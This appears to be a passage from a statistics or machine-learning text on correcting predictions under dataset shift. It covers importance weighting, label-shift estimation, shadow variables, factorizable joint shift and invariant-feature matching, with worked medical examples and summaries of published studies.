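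With many inputs, the two distributions are hard to estimate separately, but Dockès and colleagues point out that the analyst needs only their ratio. The analyst can estimate it by pooling the inputs from both datasets and training a classifier to predict which dataset each case came from. Pooling 1,000 source patients with 1,000 target patients would give 800 young patients from the source and 400 from the target, so the odds that a young patient comes from the target are 0.5. For old patients the odds are 600 to 200, or 3, and the analyst uses these odds as the weights. If the datasets differ in size, the analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio of source to target cases. The classifier has to produce accurate probabilities, but it does not need to separate the datasets well. If it does separate them well, the datasets overlap little and positivity is in doubt.

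Weighting increases variance because the result depends more heavily on a few examples. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 1,000 source patients in the example it is 500, so weighting reduces precision about as much as discarding half of the data. If only 1% of the source patients were old, those ten patients would each have a weight of 60 and together account for 60% of the total weight. The effective sample size would then be about 28.

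A compromise is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, an old patient in the original example counts about 2.4 times as much as a young one instead of six times, and the effective sample size rises to 832. The correction is incomplete, however, and the best λ depends on things the analyst does not know, such as how badly the model is misspecified. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the predictions from several values of λ and use the data to decide how much each one contributes. They prove that when the model is misspecified, the average does as well in large samples as the best possible combination of the same fits. When the model is correct, a strong enough penalty on variance moves the average towards ordinary least squares. The proofs require the weights to have an upper limit, which is a stricter form of positivity.

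Another way to reduce the variance is to leave irrelevant inputs out of the weights. Dockès and colleagues advise against including a variable that predicts selection but is unrelated to X and Y, because it makes the weights more variable without removing any bias. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) develops a related idea for models that first condense the inputs into a summary. If the summary is sufficient, meaning that the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction of Y, then in large samples weights based on the summary give an expected target error no higher than weights based on the full input, and often lower.

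The analyst may also need the target inputs to choose between models. Ordinary cross-validation picks the model that does best in the source, and weighting the validation examples corrects for this. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) describes an alternative that replaces the missing outcomes for the target inputs with predicted ones.

### Predicting smoking in the UK Biobank

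Dockès and colleagues tested importance weighting on data from the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. The task was to predict whether a participant smokes from 29 inputs, including lung function, coffee and alcohol intake, blood counts and age. They drew two samples of 100,000 people. In the "young" sample, 90% came from the youngest fifth of participants and 10% from the oldest fifth. In the "old" sample, these proportions were reversed. They trained models on 90,000 people from one sample and tested them on 9,000 people from the same sample or the other one.

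Covariate shift holds here by design. Only age determined a participant's chance of entering each sample, and age was among the inputs, so the inputs d-separate smoking from selection. Positivity holds too, because each sample contains people from both age groups.

The experiment compared a linear classifier with gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees. Both did worse when the training and test samples differed in age, and gradient boosting did better than the linear classifier in every configuration. Importance weighting improved the linear classifier under the age shift but made gradient boosting worse. Dockès and colleagues explain that the flexible model already fitted both age groups well, so weighting only added variance. If the weights depended only on age group, they would be 9 for the rarer group and 1/9 for the more common one, reducing the effective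 sample size from 90,000 participants to about 11,000.

They also tried regressing out age, which means replacing each input with the part that a regression on age does not explain. This made predictions worse in every configuration, including those without an age shift. The procedure comes from research on causal effects, where age can distort the effect of interest, but for prediction age is useful information. Removing it also reopens the path from selection through age to smoking, so the remaining inputs may no longer satisfy the condition that made the shift harmless.

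The results support comparing any correction with an uncorrected flexible model as a practical rule. They do not establish that flexible models never need weights, because even the rarer of the two broad age groups had about 9,000 of the 90,000 training examples. A smaller or more lopsided dataset might have too few examples from the rarer group for a flexible model to learn from.

### Estimating performance in the target

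Even if a model needs no correction, its measured performance may need one. In the example above, the error rate is 14% in the source and 22% in the target. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the same point about the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and the area under the ROC curve, a summary of how well a model ranks cases. These measures are averages over the inputs, although they are sometimes treated as fixed properties of a test.

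Suppose a disease affects 5% of young patients and 40% of old ones, and a model detects 90% of the cases among the young and 60% among the old. With the age shares in the table, the model detects 70% of all cases in the source and 62% in the target.

Estimating the target figure is harder if some source outcomes are missing as well. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a hospital has laboratory results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem of selective labels together with covariate shift. Their method rests on four assumptions:

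- Among source patients with the same inputs, whether an outcome is recorded is unrelated to the outcome itself.
- P(Y | X) is the same in source and target.
- Every kind of source patient has some chance of having a recorded outcome.
- No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common in the target as in the source.

Each labelled patient then gets the importance weight divided by the chance of being labelled. Suppose that the source hospital tests half of its young patients and a quarter of its old ones:

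| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Source patients | 800 | 200 |
| Labelled source patients | 400 | 50 |
| Weight for the shift | 0.5 | 3 |
| Weight for missing labels | 2 | 4 |
| Combined weight | 1 | 12 |

With error rates of 10% and 30% as before, the estimated error from the labelled patients alone is 12%. Applying only the weights for missing labels gives 14%, which is correct for the source hospital. Applying only the weights for the shift gives 19%, and the combined weights give the correct 22%. The graph has two selection steps, one into the source hospital and one into the tested group, and the inputs must separate the outcome from both.

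A second approach is to estimate the model's expected loss for each kind of patient and average this over the unlabelled target inputs. Ulichney and Coston combine the two approaches. They start with the average of the estimated losses, then add a weighted average of the errors in those estimates, measured on labelled patients. For example, if the analyst wrongly estimates a 20% error rate for old patients, the first step gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. Among the 50 labelled old patients, the actual error rate is 10 points higher than estimated. Each of these patients has a weight of 12, so the correction adds 50 × 12 × 10% / 1,000 = 6%, for a total of 22%. If the loss estimates are right, the correction averages zero even when the weights are wrong. The method therefore works if either the loss estimates or the weights are accurate, and small errors in both have little effect.

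Ulichney and Coston tested their method on records from US intensive care units, with a model trained at one hospital and applied at three others whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes and the missing labels, so that the true error was known, their method was the least biased at all three hospitals. Its advantage in overall accuracy was less clear. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, correcting only for missing labels did about as well at another, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

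They then used real laboratory outcomes, such as a raised level of BNP, a marker of heart failure. At two of the hospitals, their estimate of the error in predicting BNP was well above the figure from the labelled source data. We can't tell from these data which figure is right, because the untested patients have no results. The first assumption is also doubtful here. The inputs were demographic details, admission characteristics and the type of unit, but a doctor who orders a BNP test has usually seen signs of heart trouble. Those signs are a common cause of testing and the outcome, so omitting them from the inputs leaves a path open between the two. In Ulichney and Coston's simulations, every method they compared became more biased as such a hidden variable grew more important.

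Similar methods can estimate quantities other than a model's error. Prediction-powered inference combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for a large unlabelled one, for instance to estimate how common a disease is. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that under covariate shift the analyst must first decide whether to estimate the quantity for the unlabelled group or for both groups together, since its value generally differs between the two.

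### Predicting from causes and from effects

So far, unlabelled inputs have served to reweight what the source data show about P(Y | X). Semi-supervised learning aims to use them to learn about P(Y | X) itself. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that this should work when the model predicts a cause from its effects, which they call an anticausal task, but not when it predicts an effect from its causes, which they call a causal task.

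The argument rests on the assumption that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect. For example, knowing how many people smoke doesn't help estimate how likely a smoker is to fall ill. If X causes Y, that mechanism is P(Y | X), so extra unlabeled inputs improve only the estimate of P(X).

If Y causes X, the independent parts are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and the distribution of the inputs mixes them:

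P(x) = Σ P(x | y) P(y).

When Y causes X, P(X) and P(Y | X) both derive from P(Y) and P(X | Y), so learning about one can help in estimating the other. Suppose that a disease raises a blood marker from around 2 to around 8 and that few people have values in between. Measurements from undiagnosed people will form two clusters, and a handful of diagnoses is enough to identify which cluster is which. Recognizing handwritten digits is also anticausal, since the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the shape on the page.

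The assumption is plausible for a physical or biological process that works the same way whatever its input, but it can fail when people adjust a mechanism to suit the population. For example, if an examiner sets the pass mark so that 70% of candidates pass, the chance that a candidate of given ability will pass depends on the distribution of ability among all the candidates.

Importance weighting can still help with causal tasks, because it does not try to learn about P(Y | X) from the unlabelled inputs.

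Schölkopf and colleagues tested the prediction without running new experiments, by classifying datasets from three earlier studies as causal, anticausal/confounded, or unclear.

| Earlier study | Causal datasets | Anticausal or confounded datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Eight classification benchmarks, 11 semi-supervised methods | No significant gain on the only one | Gains on most |
| 26 classification datasets, self-training | No significant gain on any of three | Gains on several |
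| 31 regression datasets | Little gain on nine (p = 0.65) | Gains on all seven (p = 0.016) |

The regression study is the most informative, because Schölkopf and colleagues classified its datasets before analysing the results and compared each method with its own supervised version. The p-value of 0.016 is the smallest the test can give for seven datasets, so all seven improved. The evidence that causal datasets do not benefit is weaker, because there were only 13 in all, and the lack of a significant gain on so few does not show that there is none. Schölkopf and colleagues also acknowledge that the classification was partly a matter of judgement. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports the same pattern in language tasks, in a decipherment experiment and a survey of published results.

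*On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2022) formalises this argument by deriving how quickly a model's expected loss approaches the best achievable loss, given m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs. For causal tasks with an unchanged P(Y | X), the gap shrinks in proportion to k/m regardless of n, where k is the number of parameters that describe P(Y | X). For anticausal tasks without any dataset shift, the gap shrinks in proportion to (k′ + 1)/(m + n), where k′ is the number of possible outcomes. With 100 labelled and 9,900 unlabelled examples, the denominator is 100 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

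The second rate holds only if the input distribution determines its components, though it need not determine which component belongs to which outcome. Two well-shaped clusters usually meet this condition, but a single yes-or-no symptom does not, because many combinations of disease frequency and symptom rates produce the same share of people with the symptom.

The first rate depends on the assumption about mechanisms, which Wu and colleagues build into their prior over the parameters. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) simulates learning with and without this assumption. Extra unlabelled causes made no difference to the learned mechanism when the prior treated cause and mechanism as unrelated, but they slowed learning when the prior linked the two.

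### Using causes and effects together

Von Kügelgen and colleagues developed a method for models that use both causes C and effects E of the outcome, based on their graph D → C → Y → E. The unlabelled target data then contain pairs of causes and effects, and the link between them runs through the missing outcome:

P(e | c) = Σ P(y | c) P(e | y).

Suppose 80% of people with a lung disease cough, as do 20% of people without it. If half of the smokers in the unlabelled data cough, the share p of smokers with the disease must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5, so p is 50%. If 26% of the non-smokers cough, 10% of non-smokers have the disease. The analyst has learned about P(Y | C) from people without diagnoses, which is possible only because smoking and coughing were recorded for the same people.

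In practice the analyst does not know the symptom rates exactly and estimates everything together. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call their model semi-generative because it describes how Y and E arise but takes C as given:

P(y, e | c) = P(y | c) P(e | y).

The parameters are those that best fit a weighted combination of the labelled source data and the unlabelled pairs. The model leaves out the distribution of C because including it would force the model to change between domains. It describes more than P(y | c, e) because the unlabelled pairs could not help fit P(y | c, e) alone.

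In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the method cut the error rate by up to about 4 percentage points on a difficult task, and by up to about 30% of its original value on an easier one. On an artificial lung-cancer dataset with eight labelled examples, adding 256 unlabelled examples reduced the error from 23.2% to 20.8%. Adding eight more labelled examples instead reduced it to 20.6%, so the 256 unlabelled examples helped about as much as eight labelled ones.

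The method had mixed results on real measurements of proteins in cells. On the easier of two datasets, it outperformed the other methods when given four labelled examples, but other adaptation methods overtook it with 16. None of the methods did well on the harder dataset. A third protein influences several of the others in these data, which violates the assumed graph. The method also seems better suited to classification than to regression. A cause and an effect together narrow down a binary Y considerably, but many values of a continuous Y may fit the same pair about equally well.

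Importance weights can be added, since they use the distribution of C in the unlabelled data, while the relation between C and E in that data helps to estimate the mechanisms.

*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to graphs with a third kind of input, other causes of Y's effects, such as the contrast dose in the tumour example. Doses alone carry no information about tumours, but unlabelled pairs of doses and images do, through P(image | dose). The analysis implies that unlabelled data can help whenever the inputs include at least one effect of Y. The method fits a separate model for each mechanism, or a joint model where Y has both causes and effects among the inputs, and then generates artificial labelled examples to train a classifier. It outperformed the comparison methods on simulated and real data, but it requires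 the analyst to know the graph and assumes that labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution.

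## When the inputs are independent of selection given the outcome

Under label shift, the outcome Y d-separates the inputs X from the selection variable, so P(X | Y) is the same in source and target. P(Y | X) usually differs, so a model trained on the source data gives the wrong risks in the target. The correction can be estimated from unlabelled target data.

### Finding the new outcome frequencies

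The distribution of the inputs in the target is a mixture with one component for each outcome:

P_target(x) = Σ P(x | y) P_target(y)

The unlabelled target data give the left-hand side and the source data give P(x | y), so only the outcome frequencies P_target(y) are unknown.

Suppose a test flags 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people, and half of the people in the source data are sick. In the target data, the test flags 24% of people. The prevalence p in the target must satisfy 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, so p is 20%.

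The analyst can then use Bayes' rule to adjust the model's predictions:

P_target(y | x) ∝ P_source(y | x) × P_target(y) / P_source(y)

The ratio at the end is the importance weight, which under label shift depends only on the outcome. Here it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the sick and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the healthy. In the source, the odds that a flagged person is sick are 8 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.4/1.6 gives 2 to 1, so the risk falls from 89% to 67%. For someone the test does not flag, it falls from 18% to 5%.

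Positivity now requires every outcome in the target to occur in the source too. If the target population has a disease that the source lacks, the calculation will wrongly divide patients with that disease among the outcomes present in the source.

### The rank condition

The calculation fails if the test is uninformative. A test that flags 30% of the sick and 30% of the healthy will flag 30% of any population, so prevalence can't be calculated from the share flagged. In general, the distributions P(x | y) must be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Equivalently, the matrix with these distributions as its columns must have full column rank.

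With three or more outcomes, the condition can fail even if the test responds differently to each. Suppose the test flags 10% of healthy people, 45% of people with a mild form of the disease and 80% of people with a severe form. If it flags 24% of the target population, 20% might have the severe form and nobody the mild form, or 40% might have the mild form and nobody the severe form. A yes-or-no test can't determine the proportions of three outcomes, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. A second test, or a test with more than two possible results, may be enough.

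Even when the condition holds, a weak test gives imprecise estimates of prevalence. With 1,000 people from the target, the standard error of the share flagged is about 1.4 percentage points. The standard error of the prevalence is this figure divided by the difference between the flagging rates among the sick and the healthy. If the difference is 0.7, the standard error is about 1.9 points. If the test flags 30% of the sick and 25% of the healthy, the difference is only 0.05 and the standard error is about 28 points.

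### Confusion matrices and expectation maximization

If X is an image or a long medical record, P(x | y) is hard to estimate directly. The two main methods instead use the output of a classifier trained on the source data.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, set out the confusion-matrix method. Because P(X | Y) is the same in source and target, the classifier makes each kind of error equally often among people with a given true outcome. Let C_ij be the share of source cases with predicted class i and true class j, and let q_i be the share of target cases with predicted class i. The importance weights w_j then satisfy

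Σ_j C_ij w_j = q_i for every i, or Cw = q.

If the classifier simply predicts "sick" for everyone the test flags, the equations are

0.40 w_sick + 0.05 w_healthy = 0.24
0.10 w_sick + 0.45 w_healthy = 0.76,

and the solution is again 0.4 and 1.6. The best-known estimator of this kind, Black-Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), computes w = C⁻¹q from sample proportions. The classifier can be inaccurate as long as C is invertible, which is the rank condition applied to its predictions.

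The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from the source prevalence, calculates each target person's risk, and takes the average risk as its new estimate of the target prevalence. It then uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the risks with that estimate, and repeats. In the example, the estimate goes from 50% to 35%, 28% and 24%, and settles at 20%. An analyst who assumed covariate shift would stop at 35%, because under that assumption the source risks are correct for the target.

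EM uses the predicted probabilities, which contain more information than the predicted classes but must be calibrated. Among source cases with a predicted risk of 30%, for example, 30% should have the outcome. If the model is overconfident and gives flagged people a risk of 97% instead of 89%, EM estimates 28% instead of 20%. The confusion matrix still gives 20%, because it relies on measured error rates. Miller and Futoma (2023), in *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, therefore recalibrate the model on held-out labelled cases before running EM.

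*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, with suitable recalibration, EM outperformed the confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons. Zhang's own method, LEIP, did better than EM on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both methods were designed for a finite number of classes, but *Factorizable joint shift revisited* extends EM to any kind of outcome, including continuous ones.

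All of these methods produce a single estimate of the weights, which can cause problems in small samples. Li and colleagues illustrate this with prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. With 100 source cases and 100 target cases, sets based on estimated weights contained the true outcome less than 90% of the time, even though the weights were right on average.

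Their remedy is to calculate a range for each weight. They put a confidence interval around every entry of C and q, and keep every set of weights that satisfies Cw = q for some values within those intervals. In the example, if the intervals are 75–85% for the share of the sick that the test flags, 7–13% for the healthy and 21–27% for the target, the prevalence could be anywhere from 11% to 29%. With many classes, linear programming finds the smallest and largest value of each weight. The ranges are valid in samples of any size, and Li and colleagues prove that they are never wider than those from an earlier method that solves the equations by elimination, using intervals in place of numbers.

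### Why this does not contradict the recovery theorem

Label shift holds in the graph X → Y → S, and the calculation above applies. But the recovery theorem seems to rule out such a correction, because it implies that P(Y | X) is not recoverable from the selected data in that graph.

There is no contradiction, partly because the theorem assumes no data from the target. A study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people would produce the same source data in a population with a prevalence of 20% as in one with a prevalence of 50%. But the test would flag 24% of the first population and 45% of the second, so unlabelled target data can distinguish them.

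The other reason is that Bareinboim and colleagues use a stricter standard, which requires recovery to succeed for every distribution that fits the graph, even when the analyst also has population data on some variables. In the pair of models from the previous section, the inputs carried no information about Y, so the rank condition failed. One such pair makes P(y | x) unrecoverable by this standard, even if the correction works for nearly every other distribution.

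Evans and Didelez (2015), in *Recovering from Selection Bias using Marginal Structure in Discrete Models*, distinguish this strict standard from generic identifiability, which allows recovery to fail for a negligible set of distributions. For example, every possible yes-or-no test is a point in a square whose axes are the share of the sick and the share of the healthy that the test flags. The uninformative tests lie on the diagonal where the two shares are equal, which has no area. Recovery from target inputs succeeds everywhere off the diagonal, but estimates are very imprecise close to it. Evans and Didelez also warn that the exceptions can include models of interest, such as those in which selection is unrelated to some of the measured variables.

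They show that recovery is sometimes possible without any target data, if the analyst knows that two variables are independent in the population. Consider a study that recruits people according to whether they have a disease, and records a genetic variant and an environmental exposure that are independent in the population. To adapt their numbers, suppose that half of the sick and half of the healthy have the variant, and likewise for the exposure. Suppose also that 80% of the sick have both factors or neither, compared with 40% of the healthy. Because the factors are independent in the population, 50% of people must have both or neither. The prevalence p therefore satisfies 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.5, so it is 25%.

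This method requires the independence to be exact, and it can produce two solutions or none. If there is no solution, the assumed independence is wrong.

### Shadow variables

Statisticians who work on missing data have studied the same problem under a different name. *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* (Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng, 2015) considers an outcome Y that is missing for some people, for reasons that may depend on Y itself. A shadow variable is observed for everyone, is associated with Y, and is independent of whether Y is missing given the value of Y.

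One example is a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers did not return their assessments, perhaps partly because of what they would have reported. A parent's report was available for every child. This report is likely to agree with the teacher's view but is probably unrelated to whether a teacher with a given view responds, so it can serve as a shadow variable.

Miller and Futoma point out that this assumption is the same as label shift. The people with recorded outcomes are the source, the people without them are the target, and the shadow variable is the input X. Statisticians working with missing data more often assume that outcomes are missing at random given the inputs, which corresponds to covariate shift.

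The choice between these assumptions can change the estimate substantially. Suppose that parents report a problem for 80% of the children whom teachers would assess as having one, and for 10% of the rest. Half of the assessed children have a problem, and parents report one for 24% of the unassessed children. These are the numbers from the medical test, so the estimate for the unassessed children is 20% under label shift and 35% if assessments are missing at random. In Miller and Futoma's experiments, no method was best in every setting, and they recommend checking how much the conclusions depend on the assumption.

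When the outcome Y and the shadow variable are both binary, Miao and colleagues explain why recovery is possible by counting unknowns and equations. Three unknowns describe the joint distribution of the two variables, and two more give the chance of observing Y at each of its values. The data supply five equations, which have a unique solution because the variables are associated. In their counterexample, the outcome has three values and the shadow variable is binary, and recovery fails for the same reason as it does with the test for mild and severe disease.

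For continuous variables, the usual counterpart of the rank condition is completeness, which requires that different distributions of the outcome always give different distributions of the shadow variable. Common regression models can provide enough structure for recovery. For example, Miao and colleagues show that recovery is possible when Y equals any function of a continuous shadow variable plus independent noise, if the noise meets some regularity conditions.

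Miao and colleagues also allow missingness to depend on measured covariates. In the earlier study of loud music and hearing loss, for example, label shift did not hold overall, but among people of the same age, P(X | Y) was the same in the study and the population. With population data on age and exposure, an analyst could solve for the frequency of hearing loss within each age group, if the rank condition holds in each group. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) describes a similar assumption, sparse joint shift, in which some inputs may shift while the rest keep the same distribution given those inputs and the outcome.

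If completeness fails, the data may still narrow the range of possible answers. In the example with mild and severe disease, we can't work out how common each form is from the 24% flagged, but between 20% and 40% of the target population must have the disease in some form, and no more than 20% can have the severe form.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) develops this approach for customer ratings. Many customers leave no rating, and whether a customer leaves one may depend on how satisfied they were. Suppose that 40% of customers leave a rating from 1 to 5, with an average of 4. The average for all customers could be as low as 2.2, if the rest would all have given a 1, or as high as 4.6, if they would all have given a 5.

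To narrow this range, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong have a language model read the transcript of each customer's conversation and estimate a quantity such as satisfaction. They call the estimate a weak shadow variable because they assume it is independent of the decision to leave a rating, given the true rating, but do not assume completeness. Linear programs then find the smallest and largest averages compatible with the data. In partly simulated experiments based on real customer-service conversations, the intervals were about 89% narrower than without the language model's output.

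The bounds can be right even if the language model's estimate is inaccurate, but they still depend on the independence assumption. For example, a customer in a hurry may write curt messages and also skip the rating, so the estimate would be related to the missing rating for a reason other than satisfaction. In the experiments, once the actual rating was known, the language model's estimates added little or nothing to predictions of who left a rating.

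### Selection on both inputs and outcome

Selection often depends on both X and Y. Suppose that a study invites sick people more often than healthy ones, and that old people are half as likely as young people to accept, whether or not they are sick. The chance of entry is then one function of the inputs multiplied by another function of the outcome. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, analyses this kind of shift, in which the importance weight has the form

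P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y) = g(x) b(y).

Factorizable joint shift reduces to covariate shift when b is constant and to label shift when g is constant. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* shows that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

For a binary outcome, the function g cancels when we calculate the odds of Y = 1 at a given x:

target odds = k × source odds, where k = b(1) / b(0).

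One number, k, is therefore enough to correct every prediction. Unlabelled target data cannot determine it, because for any value of k there is a function g that reproduces the target inputs exactly. In the example of the medical test, all of the following are compatible with a target in which the test flags 24%:

| k | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (label shift) | 67% | 5% | 20% |
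| 1 (covariate shift) | 89% | 18% | 35% |
| 4 | 97% | 47% | 59% |

The share flagged no longer determines the prevalence, as it did under pure label shift, because the share may also have changed through g. Tasche criticises an earlier method, joint importance aligning, which its developers said could estimate both functions from unlabelled data. Tasche argues that the version for unlabelled data implicitly assumes covariate shift, which would explain why it tended to return covariate shift.

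Tasche proves that, for a binary outcome, also knowing the prevalence in the target is enough to determine k uniquely, as long as the inputs carry some information about the outcome. If a disease registry gave a prevalence of 59%, for example, k would have to be 4. With more than two outcomes, there are more constants to find, and Tasche does not prove that the solution is unique.

The source model also remains useful for ranking. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number does not change their order, so a hospital that wants to examine the hundred patients at highest risk can use the model without knowing k.

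These results hold only if the two influences on selection multiply. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, the chance of entry differed between subgroups only among people with Y = 1. The shift was therefore not factorizable if the subgroup was among the inputs, and correcting it would have required a different k for each subgroup.

### When only part of the input is stable

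The target may also differ in how the outcome produces the inputs, so that the domain indicator D has arrows to both Y and X. Label-shift methods can then be badly wrong. In the earlier sepsis example, the new monitors would cause a label-shift calculation to show a threefold rise in sepsis that had not occurred.

*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) measures the effect of such changes on three label-shift estimators, including BBSE and EM, which were used to estimate how common each class was in the target as a step towards labelling the target cases. On measurements of single cells, they achieved only 5–18% of the improvement in recall that the true class frequencies would have brought. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in different styles, they achieved 29–43%. Two methods that match source cases to similar target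 cases did better. One reached 69% on the cells and the other 59% on the objects, but neither was best on both.

No method can solve this problem without further assumptions. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) gives an example with X = 2Y + a + noise, where both the offset a and the average of Y may differ in the target. If the average of X is 3, then Y may average 1.5 with no offset, 1 with an offset of 1, or 0 with an offset of 3. The target inputs have the same distribution in all three cases.

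One option is to find a part of the input that D does not affect directly. If two hospitals have different monitors but use the same laboratory test, the test result is independent of the hospital given the patient's disease status, so an analyst can use it to estimate the prevalence. Such a feature is a conditionally invariant component, a function of X whose distribution given Y is the same in every domain. If the graph does not identify one, the analyst can look for functions of X that meet this condition across several labelled source datasets and assume that they also meet it in the target.

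A popular alternative, domain-invariant projection (DIP), needs only one source. It looks for features with the same overall distribution in source and target, and predicts Y from them. Chen and Bühlmann compare it with ordinary regression on the source data in three small linear examples. The table shows the mean squared error in the target:

| Setting | Source regression | DIP | Best linear model |
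|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs cause Y, and the inputs shift | 0.20 | 16.33 | 0.20 |
| Y causes the inputs, and only their mechanisms shift | 2.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Y causes the inputs, and Y shifts as well | 0.20 | 4.07 | 0.04 |

DIP does well in the second setting because matching removes the offsets and the distribution of Y stays the same. In the other two settings, the average of Y changes. The version of DIP in these examples forces the average prediction to be the same in source and target, so its predictions don't reflect any of that change. The average of Y falls by 4 in the first setting, which adds 4² = 16 to the squared error, and by 2 in the last, which adds 2² = 4.

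Chen and Bühlmann's method, conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), first uses several labelled sources to find a conditionally invariant combination of the inputs, which serves as a proxy for Y. It then subtracts from each input the part that should vary with the proxy and applies the matching step to what remains.

For example, suppose a laboratory value T tracks Y one for one in every hospital, and a monitor reading X₁ equals 2Y plus an offset that depends on the hospital. In the target, the average of T is 2 higher than in the source, and the average of X₁ is 7 higher. The change in T implies that the average of Y is also 2 higher, which accounts for 4 of the 7 points. The remaining 3 must come from a difference in the monitors' offsets. If another reading, X₂, has the same unexplained rise of 3, the model can use X₁ − X₂, in which the two rises cancel.

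CIRM reduces the error from a change in Y but does not eliminate it. Chen and Bühlmann's formula divides the squared change in the average of Y by the square of a number that is greater than 1 and grows as the inputs become more informative. If that number is 5, a change of 2 adds 4/25 = 0.16 to the squared error, compared with 4 for DIP.

The guarantee applies to linear models in which Y causes all the inputs and the domains differ only in their averages. It also requires the target's offsets to be a combination of differences already seen among the sources. If all the source hospitals used the same laboratory kit and the target uses another, T will look stable in the source data but be misleading in the target. Adding more varied sources makes this less likely but may leave fewer components that are stable across all of them.

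### Matching the wrong classes

Matching the overall distribution of a feature across domains can pair the sick in the source with the healthy in the target, even if the outcome frequencies have not changed. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) call a feature label-flipping if its correlation with the outcome is positive in one domain and negative in the other.

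Suppose half of the patients at each of two hospitals are sick, and each image has a mark showing which of two scanners produced it. At the source hospital, scanner A scans 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. At the target hospital, it scans 10% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones. Scanner A produces half of the images at both hospitals, so the mark passes DIP's test. A model that relies only on the mark is right 90% of the time at the source and 10% of the time at the target.

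A conditionally invariant component can reveal the problem without target outcomes. Suppose that a laboratory test is positive for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy at both hospitals, and that its result is unrelated to the choice of scanner given disease status. In the source, 37% of patients have both a positive test and an image from scanner A, compared with 13% in the target. Wu, Chen and colleagues' method, JointDIP, therefore matches the joint distribution of the features and the invariant component between source and target, which makes it less likely to select a label-flipping feature.

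The same idea can detect failures of other methods. In the example, predictions based on the scanner disagree with predictions based on the test for 74% of target patients. When the two disagree, at least one is wrong, and the test-based predictions are wrong for only 20% of patients. The scanner-based model must therefore be wrong for at least 54%. Its true error rate is 90%, so the bound is loose, but it is enough to reject the model. The bound holds only if the test is as stable as the analyst believes.

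Wu, Chen and colleagues also combine invariant components with the confusion-matrix method. A classifier that uses only such components makes each kind of error at the same rate in source and target. The equation Cw = q therefore holds for its predictions, even if other inputs have shifted in ways that violate the label shift assumption. The analyst can then use the estimated weights to retrain the classifier for the target.

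These methods work best when all the inputs are effects of Y. If some are causes, such as smoking in a model that predicts lung disease, a change in them also changes the distribution of Y. Matching can then do harm, as in the first row of the table above. Chen and Bühlmann show how to reduce the mixed problem to the simpler one if the analyst already knows which inputs are causes. The general case was still open in late 2026, according to *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*.

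## When the variables that drive selection can be measured

Sometimes the inputs do not separate the outcome from selection, but the analyst can record the variables that link the two. Suppose a clinic tests people for an infection (Y), and people with symptoms (Z) are more likely to come (S). The graph contains the chain Y → Z → S. Age (X) does not block this chain, so at any given age the people who come are more often infected than those who stay away. But among people of the same age with the same symptoms, infection is independent of whether they come.

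The simplest remedy is to add Z to the inputs, as the hospital in the tumour example could do with the contrast dose. But a health service deciding which age groups to invite for testing does not know who has symptoms. It needs P(Y | X) for the whole population, which it can recover by combining the clinic's records with a second dataset.

### Averaging over the extra variable

The laws of probability allow the analyst to split P(y | x) according to the value of Z:

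P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x).

Since Y is independent of S given X and Z, the first factor is the same among selected units as in the population:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z, S = 1) P(z | x).

We can estimate P(y | x, z, S = 1) from source data that include Z, and P(z | x) from unlabelled target data that include both X and Z.

In the clinic's records for one age group, 60% of people with symptoms are infected and 20% of people without. Symptoms are present in 75% of those who come for a test but in only 25% of the population of that age. The two infection rates are

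- among people tested: 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50
- in the population: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30.

A model trained only on the clinic's records to predict infection from age would give 50% instead of 30%. Importance weights based on age would not change this, because everyone in the age group would get the same weight.

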